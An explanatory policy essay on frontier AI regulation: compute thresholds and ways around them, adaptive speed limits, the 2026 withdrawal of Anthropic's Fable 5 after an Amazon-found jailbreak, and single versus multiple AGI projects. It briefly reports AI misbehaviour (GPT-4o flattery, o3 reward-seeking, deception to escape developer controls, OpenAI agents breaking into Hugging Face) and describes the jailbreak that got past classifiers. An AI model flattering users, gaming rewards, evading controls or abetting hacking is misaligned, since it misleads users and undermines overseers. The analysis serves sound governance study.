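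Several of these duties could help someone find a fault. All three states require large developers to send summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is useful because Anthropic's staff discovered the most worrying early behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview during internal use. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report a serious danger. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditors can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, but they are checking whether the company has complied with the law and don't have to test the model themselves.

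The laws do less to make anyone fix a fault. The most direct requirement is the EU's duty to reduce risks, and Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model. The three states can only impose fines, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation, a small amount compared with the hundreds of millions a run can cost. The federal government relied on other powers when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

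The American laws would also not cover most of the faults in the earlier cases. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so GPT-4o's flattery would not qualify. The April update might not have required a new public report, because each developer sets its own test for a substantial modification and OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle. Reward-seeking of the kind found in o3 would not be reportable by itself. A developer has to report deception only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the model used it to escape the developer's controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

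### Ways around the threshold

A fixed threshold goes out of date as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computation used for frontier training doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs become 64 times larger in three years, and models that are no longer near the frontier also pass the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for a new threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in late July, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

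*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that as algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover many ordinary models and may still miss a dangerous one.

All four laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, but none counts computation at the time of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that both have become more important. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules and finds that none attaches a duty to computation at the time of use.

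Answering a question takes about two operations per parameter for each token the model writes. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as much and may solve a much harder problem. Its training compute is the same either way, so a law based only on training compute applies equally to both uses.

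Developers can also copy much of a large model's ability into a small one by training the small one on the large one's output, a method called distillation. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, but not the computation used to train the model that generated it. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens to train a 40-billion-parameter model, generating them takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small model on them takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total is about half the EU's threshold, even though the small model was trained on the output of a model well above the threshold and may have picked up its faults.

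Splitting one large run into many small ones is a less effective way around these laws. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after the main pretraining run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. Four successive runs of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and pass the threshold. The American laws also add later training to the original run. The count restarts only if the developer moves to a new set of weights, for instance by distillation.

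All these totals come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no regime with an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure is right, or whether a company has reported all its runs. Finding unreported runs would still require someone to look for them, even though large runs may be hard to hide in principle.

### Choosing companies instead of models

Defenders of thresholds admit that they are crude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes them as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure, since most risks increase gradually and a threshold is a sharp cutoff. On this view, regulators use computation only to decide where to look first. The EU can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact justify them, and a company can argue that a model above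 it is not among the most advanced.

Governments can also revise the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a panel of experts that meets regularly to do so. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the state's definitions. Bertuzzi's report shows the weakness of relying on revisions, because the power to revise a threshold helps only if somebody uses it. Frequent changes would also make it harder for companies to plan.

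A more thorough answer is to first choose which companies the law covers. New York's original law covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computation for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also set a much lower threshold of $5 million for models derived from frontier models, which would have covered many distilled ones. The legislature then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and the amended text has no separate threshold for distilled models.

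A company's revenue is easy to check, and it doesn't change if the company splits up its training runs or shifts computation from training to use. But a new company could raise billions from investors and train an enormous model before selling anything. In California, it would have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about its model, though it would not need a safety framework.

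The American laws only partly regulate companies as a whole, because even the richest developer's duties apply only to its models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule covering everything a large developer trains would better address some of the faults described earlier. For instance, Anthropic's scoring error was in its training process and affected three models, so an inspector who examined that process might have found it, whatever the size of each model. But inspecting a whole company takes more staff and gives the government access to far more of its private work.

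### A speed limit

A fixed threshold treats a developer that goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP in one step much like one that takes ten steps to get there. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), examines an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far a company may expand a technology in each period. The regulator sets each cap based on what people have learned so far.

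In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn more as the technology expands and as time passes. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, either because others suffer part of the harm or because it gains more than its share from success. It may also know things the regulator doesn't. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both, but has to choose without knowing how the company learns about the risks or exactly how willing it is to take them. The company can never reverse an expansion.

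Suppose there are two periods, and the technology has a three-in-four chance of being beneficial. At full scale it is worth 10 to society in each period if it is beneficial, and −20 if it is harmful. A trial at one-tenth of full scale has a tenth of the effect, and shows by the second period which kind of technology it is. The company receives all the benefit but suffers only a quarter of the harm. These are the expected totals over both periods:

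| Plan | Value to society | Value to the company | Value to society if the company could withdraw the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Trial first, then full scale if it is beneficial | 7.25 | 8 | 7.75 |

Going to full scale at once is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 to society in each period, or 5 in total. Starting with a trial is worth only 0.25 in the first period. In the second, society gets the full benefit if the technology is good (0.75 × 10 = 7.5) and is left with only the harm from the small trial if it is bad (0.25 × −2 = −0.5), which brings the total to 7.25. Society should therefore prefer the trial, but the company would go to full scale at once. A speed limit prevents this by allowing a tenth of full scale in the first period, and more in the second only if the trial goes well.

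Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a limit of this kind gives society the best possible guarantee in the worst case. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only the evidence it can see. If the company knows nothing more than the regulator, no rule can do better than this, so no rule can guarantee more than 7.25 in the example. If the company does know more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. Because the company likes risk more than society does, any information that makes it slow down would also make society want it to slow down. Society can therefore expect at least 7.25 whatever the company knows.

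The paper also proves that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that both has this guarantee and would never give the regulator a reason to replace it. This is valuable because companies are likely to test a rule they expect the government to abandon.

The guarantee can require society to give up a large benefit. If the company knew from the start that the technology was beneficial, the limit would reduce society's benefit in the first period by 9, the difference between full scale and the trial. The result concerns the worst case and does not show that a speed limit is best on average.

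The last column of the table shows how much depends on the assumption that growth can't be reversed. If the company could withdraw a harmful technology after the first period, going to full scale at once would be worth 10, more than the trial. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within months, so the assumption fits poorly for a model that stays on its developer's servers and has a good substitute. It fits much better for an open-weight model or one that people have come to depend on. It also fits if the harm is permanent, even when the model is easy to withdraw.

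Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that AI needs a speed limit now, and they leave open where a limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

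### Would a cap store up a larger jump?

Some proposed international agreements would go further than the four laws and ban the largest runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. The strictest would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the two loosest would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher.

A common objection is that such a cap would lead to the kind of giant step it was meant to prevent. Companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms, and developers could use all these gains at once when the cap ended. Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP lasts for three years, while the computation available for a single run keeps doubling every six months from that level. Developers could then train a model with 64 times as much computation as the cap had allowed. If better algorithms also halve the computation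 needed each year, matching the new run with the algorithms of three years earlier would take 512 times the capped amount. Without the cap, developers would have reached that point through a series of models, with a chance to find faults in each.

The jump would probably be smaller than that. Developers would use most of their better algorithms straight away in runs below the cap, rather than save them up for three years. The eightfold gain would then arrive gradually, so models would keep improving under the cap, and the jump at the end would be about 64 times. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips for giant runs, but they would still want chips to serve customers and could later switch some of those to training.

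The cap could end gradually. If each new run could be at most four times as large as the last one that had passed its tests, a 64-fold increase would take three steps, with testing after each. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem doesn't settle whether this kind of speed limit is a good idea. In their model, nothing accumulates while a company waits, and the regulator may allow a very large step after good news, as in the example where the technology grows tenfold in one period.

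Another remedy is to limit how fast developers can compute. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would also forbid processing speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the top speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. At the higher limit, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 116 days, and at the lower one more than three years. A developer with many spare chips could not use them all at once. But Microsoft's Fairwater design joins hundreds of thousands of chips, so developers would have to divide up or slow down machines they have already paid for.

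These remedies work only while the rule is in force. If a government suddenly repeals it, or a country leaves the agreement, the stored-up chips become available at once.

Even then, the delay might have been worthwhile if people had used it to improve their tests. Researchers published the method for measuring reward-seeking 15 months after OpenAI released o3, so a delay of that length would have let OpenAI use the method before release. But some faults appear only in models larger than anyone has trained. Three more years of work on smaller models might produce much better tests for known faults and still leave people unprepared for new ones.

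## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Unlike a cap on training, which applies before a model exists, this intervention stopped models that were already on sale. Its speed supports the view that a few large projects are easier to control than many small ones, but it is much less clear that the withdrawal corrected anything.

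### From the executive order to the return

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed government agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order specified that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence.

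A week later, long before the framework was due, Anthropic released its two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's customers from using the same ability.

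Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government heard about their report, and Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

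On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. The administration had pressured it to do so, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls this "de facto" licensing. The disclaimer in the June order did not prevent it, because the disclaimer applied only to the voluntary framework and Commerce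 had used a separate export law. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick himself wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### A disputed fault

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. The letter did not identify a fault for Anthropic to fix.

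*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Every model it tested did, including five older Claude models, two from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

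If those tests are right, the Amazon report gave little reason to withdraw Fable 5 in particular. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. But a minor jailbreak can be an early sign of a serious one, and a serious one would have given anyone with an account access to the hacking ability of Mythos 5. Anthropic's best answer is that testers, including some from the US government, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

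The two sides had no agreed standard to appeal to. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two, but it might score high on the third, since asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. The company has not yet explained how to combine the scores, so the two sides could have agreed on all four and still disagreed about withdrawal.

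### Stopping and correcting

Anthropic could stop the models within hours because they ran on servers under its control, but correcting the fault took more than two weeks. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported no change to Fable 5's weights. The repair was a better filter in front of the same model, so the size of the original training run made no difference to it. The 99 per cent figure applies to only one known technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model against all jailbreaks.

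The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose customers send a million coding requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the others. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the blocked requests are harmless. The customers who sent them get an answer from a weaker model. That is an acceptable trade-off if the danger is serious, but a poor one if the dangerous requests would have worked on the weaker model anyway.

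Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for their tests. This could help officials find the next fault sooner. However, Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and might have agreed to much of this without the withdrawal.

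The order may have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein notes that barring foreign staff from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. Anthropic also said on 12 June that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Engineers need details of a problem to correct it, but officials can order a company to stop without providing them.

The withdrawal could also make mistakes harder to correct in the longer term. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, complains that the government penalised a company that had loudly warned about its own model's hacking abilities. If developers conclude that publicising a risk could lose them their newest product, they will have a reason to keep quiet about the next risk.

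### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been available for only three days. Few customers could have come to depend on it so quickly, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. The company apologised for the disruption but gave no figure for the cost.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but they were defending computer systems, and the loss left American allies with weaker cyber defences, according to Axios. Foreign partners also waited longest. The 26 June approval restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called American policy "volatile" and argued that it undercut safety and governance worldwide. A foreign hospital or ministry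 choosing a model now has to consider that the US government could cut off access to it.

The limits on GPT-5.6 were less disruptive, because OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new model but nobody had to remove one from a working product. However, officials had less evidence of how people would use the model, which is the tradeoff Collingridge described.

### Models that nobody can recall

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best hosted ones. Neither governments nor developers can recall published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is before publication, when only the developer has a copy.

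If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have produced the attack code in the Amazon report with Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Withdrawing Mythos 5, however, could delay public access to its strongest abilities. If open-weight models were six months behind, the delay would be at most about six months, which could be enough to repair a good deal of vulnerable software.

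Export control law is an awkward fit here. The controls apply most clearly to model weights, as Rozenshtein notes, but Fable 5's customers never received any. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that sending someone an answer counts as exporting the model. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it stated that merely potential access to a technology does not "release" it. Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies distil a model's abilities into their own. The essay responds that a determined programmer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as releasing the source code.

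Nobody outside Anthropic had the weights, which made the models easy to withdraw but also made the order legally doubtful. The weights of open-weight models, by contrast, are plainly technology, but the export rules exempt widely published software. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) also finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

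### Could outsiders judge the decision?

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. Two days later, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the law may require. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

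Most of the public technical evidence came from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the jailbreak. Anthropic's account was also how the public learned that government testers agreed both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less to the models' return than the negotiations did.

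Suspicions that the government had other motives were hard to dispel. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. The government's later restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken the case that it was singling out Anthropic. They don't rule this out, because the government asked OpenAI to delay a release but ordered Anthropic to recall one.

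The government finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text and for records of its legal basis. On 30 October the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages and included a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November.

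The framework is too recent to explain what Commerce did in June. But without it, customers can't tell what might trigger another withdrawal, and outsiders can't check whether the government applies the same standard to every company. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping such tests classified while publishing the criteria for which models the government will review.

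### Many developers, hospitals and banks

Withdrawing a model is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real is above *C*/*H*, where *C* is the daily cost of lost use and *H* is the value of the harm that withdrawal would prevent each day if the danger is real. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a day.

| Situation | Harm prevented (*H*) | Cost of withdrawal (*C*) | Withdraw if the danger is at least this likely |
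|---|---|---|---|
| New model, no equivalent elsewhere | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| New model, but other models could do four-fifths of the harm | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Hospitals and banks depend on it, no equivalent elsewhere | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| They depend on it, and other models could do four-fifths of the harm | 10 | 30 | never |

If there were only one developer, a single letter might be enough to remove a dangerous ability. In June, removing the ability shown in the Amazon report would have required orders covering at least eight other models from three companies, one of them in China. Having many developers makes withdrawing any one model less disruptive because customers can switch to a rival, but attackers can switch too.

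The administration's policy could make future withdrawals harder. The June order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic has also announced an alliance with DXC, an IT company, to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. If a model had been part of those systems for a year, a withdrawal order that took effect on a Friday evening could do more damage than the fault it was meant to stop.

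Commerce's list of approved organisations suggests a compromise in which essential users keep the model while everyone else loses it. This works if the danger comes from hostile users, as the government feared with Fable 5, but not if the model itself gives bad medical advice or approves fraudulent payments, because the hospitals and banks on the list would still be using it.

They would then need a replacement that they had already tested and that didn't have the same fault. An older model from the same company might share it. On 12 June, customers who lost Fable 5 could fall back on Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 was among the models that could write the same attack code.

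## One AI project or several, and the lesson of the Boeing 737 MAX

Attackers who lose access to one company's model can switch to another's, unless only one developer exists. Some propose merging the leading companies' work into a single national or international project, which governments could inspect in one place and stop with one decision. Critics expect such a project to take larger steps and to have fewer people able to point out its mistakes. Aviation offers a partial test, because two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build most of the world's large airliners under strict supervision.

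### Proposals for a single project

Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any economically useful task a human can. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation, as Berg and Ho recount in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025). The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership of the existing companies, and in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He notes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management in the name of safety.

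Other proposals are international. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes letting one institution develop advanced AI while its member states ban everyone else from doing so. The paper leaves open how governments could agree on such a ban.

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite network. His earlier report with Rose Hadshar, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), argues that a commercial organisation is a closer model than a weapons project or a physics laboratory because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

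The nine founding members in MacAskill's proposed project are the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, with the rest going to other countries and investors. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the US could decide most questions alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights.

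These rules make a model hard to release and easy to stop, as Collingridge would presumably have wanted. But MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include starting a larger training run, so the US could apparently start one even if everyone else objected.

Nobody has built anything like this. The nearest recent step is the European Future AI Initiative, which seven countries and the European Commission announced on 2 December 2026. It combines public computing capacity with private investment in one laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory would add a developer without changing the existing ones.

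### How large a run could one project fund?

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that an American project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run they knew of in July 2025 and about 10,000 times GPT-4's.

The first estimate assumes that the government spends the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, or $244 billion a year, for three years. It also assumes that four-fifths of the money buys chips and that computing power per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year. If the chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second estimate, based on projected sales of Nvidia chips in the US, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

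Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible because companies already plan to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to put the project first in the queue. Power stations above 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, so the schedule depends heavily on those powers. The estimate also leaves out a possible war over Taiwan, the effect of so much buying on chip prices, and most of the time that trial runs take. With only a year left and no such project under way in the US, the date looks unrealistic, but the size is still a useful guide to what a determined government could attempt.

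If computation could increase at most fourfold between tests, reaching a run 500 times as large would take five steps. A single project could take all five, and without a rival it would have more time to do so. But a government that has spent $700 billion to get ahead of China may not want to wait for five rounds of tests. Berg and Ho calculate that merging the companies without any extra money would multiply the computation available to the largest project by only four or five, or roughly one step.

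MacAskill's project would deliberately take larger steps, funding runs three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise carry out, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down later. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner, and would "gladly" trade that for more control over its development. The trade is sensible if the dangerous faults appear late and the project does slow down in time. But if a serious fault appears during one of the early, enlarged runs, the project will have skipped the smaller models that might have revealed it sooner.

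### What merging might improve

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Hadshar and Tom Davidson find some merit in each of the main arguments for merging Western AGI projects, though usually less than its supporters hope.

Companies that fear losing to a rival may cut safety work. A single project would reduce this pressure because it would have no Western rival, but governments could also reduce it by regulating the companies instead of merging them. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition, which leads companies to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

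A single project might be easier to protect from theft, because it would have fewer security systems to breach and the government's best defences. But some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow with a project's total size. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and China might start trying to steal its weights earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think theft would be harder but the motive stronger, and they can't say which effect would be larger.

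The power to pause is probably the most attractive benefit of a single project. MacAskill thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself. The project needs a lead to pause, and combining the West's chips would increase that lead unless China responded by combining its own. A government that justifies the merger by the need to beat China will also find it hard to explain why the project should stop.

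A single government project would be simpler to inspect, because it would have one set of records and one chain of command. But inspection would also be less independent, because the government would be inspecting its own project. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because people doubted that it could do both. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) offers a partial remedy. The project would have internal auditors, and a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development.

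Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have less reason to sell its best models widely, and would work closely with a government that is already powerful. A small group inside it could more easily give the models secret loyalties, since few outsiders would have the expertise to find them. The designers could add checks and balances, but these would be policies that a project with no remaining competitors could abandon. Hadshar and Davidson describe their conclusion as very uncertain, and think the difference between a good and a bad single project matters more than the number of projects.

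They also doubt that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and still cover their costs.

They suggest a compromise in which the central project does only the pretraining and safety testing, while many companies adapt and sell its models. This would combine one giant step with many small ones. Companies could correct behavioural faults separately, as they do now, but every product would inherit any fault from the shared pretraining.

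### What rivals are good for

The usual argument for trying several approaches goes back at least to 1961, when the economist Richard Nelson argued that, if nobody knows which design will work, it can be worth starting several and dropping the worse ones as results come in. If each of four independent approaches has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The method works best when early results are quick and cheap, because little money is then spent on the designs that are dropped.

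The Manhattan Project pursued several approaches at once, using different methods to enrich uranium while also making plutonium. In 1944 its scientists found that their plutonium bomb design would not work, because reactor-made plutonium released stray neutrons too often. They switched to implosion, a design that a smaller group had been studying. So a single project can keep its options open if its leaders fund work that looks unpromising. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The Manhattan Project analogy is often used to support concentrating on a single approach, even though the project didn't do that.

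Governments can also fund a giant project too early. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) points out that no amount of American spending in 1932 would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on simultaneously. The US defence research agency made this mistake with AI when it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what would now be called AGI, with only a primitive understanding of what building it would take. Levin and Maas judged in 2020 that AI was probably still not ready for a giant project. Progress since then makes that judgement look dated, but a government could still fund the wrong method.

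Nelson's argument applies when only one approach has to succeed. But safety may require every project to avoid disaster, in which case adding projects can increase the danger. Suppose four developers each have a 5 per cent chance of building a model with a catastrophic fault. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project of the same quality.

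Rivals can reverse this result if they find each other's faults. If each of the other three developers has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a fault in time, all three miss only one fault in eight, and the total risk falls to about 2.5 per cent. The break-even point is a 37 per cent chance of each rival spotting the fault. Real developers use similar methods and data, so they probably miss some of the same faults, which raises the break-even point.

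Rivals sometimes find faults in each other's models. Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own AI models, discovered the Fable 5 jailbreak. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. But neither company had to take part, and testing a rival's finished model reveals little about how the rival trained it.

### Aviation's record

Flying has become much safer while the number of airliner manufacturers has fallen. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Over the same half-century, Lockheed stopped making airliners and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, leaving Boeing and Airbus as the two main makers of large jets.

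The improvement owes much to better engines, cockpit warnings, simulators and the study of past accidents, and having fewer manufacturers didn't cause it. Still, a concentrated industry was able to keep correcting its mistakes for decades. Its mistakes were much easier to find and correct because an airliner flies thousands of ordinary flights, crashes are impossible to overlook, and a flight recorder preserves what happened.

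### The 737 MAX

Competition between just two companies, Airbus and Boeing, was enough to create a race. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its bestselling jet with more efficient engines. The next year, when a large airline was about to order the A320neo, Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Updating the 737, which first flew in 1967, allowed Boeing to reuse much of the earlier certification and pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee.

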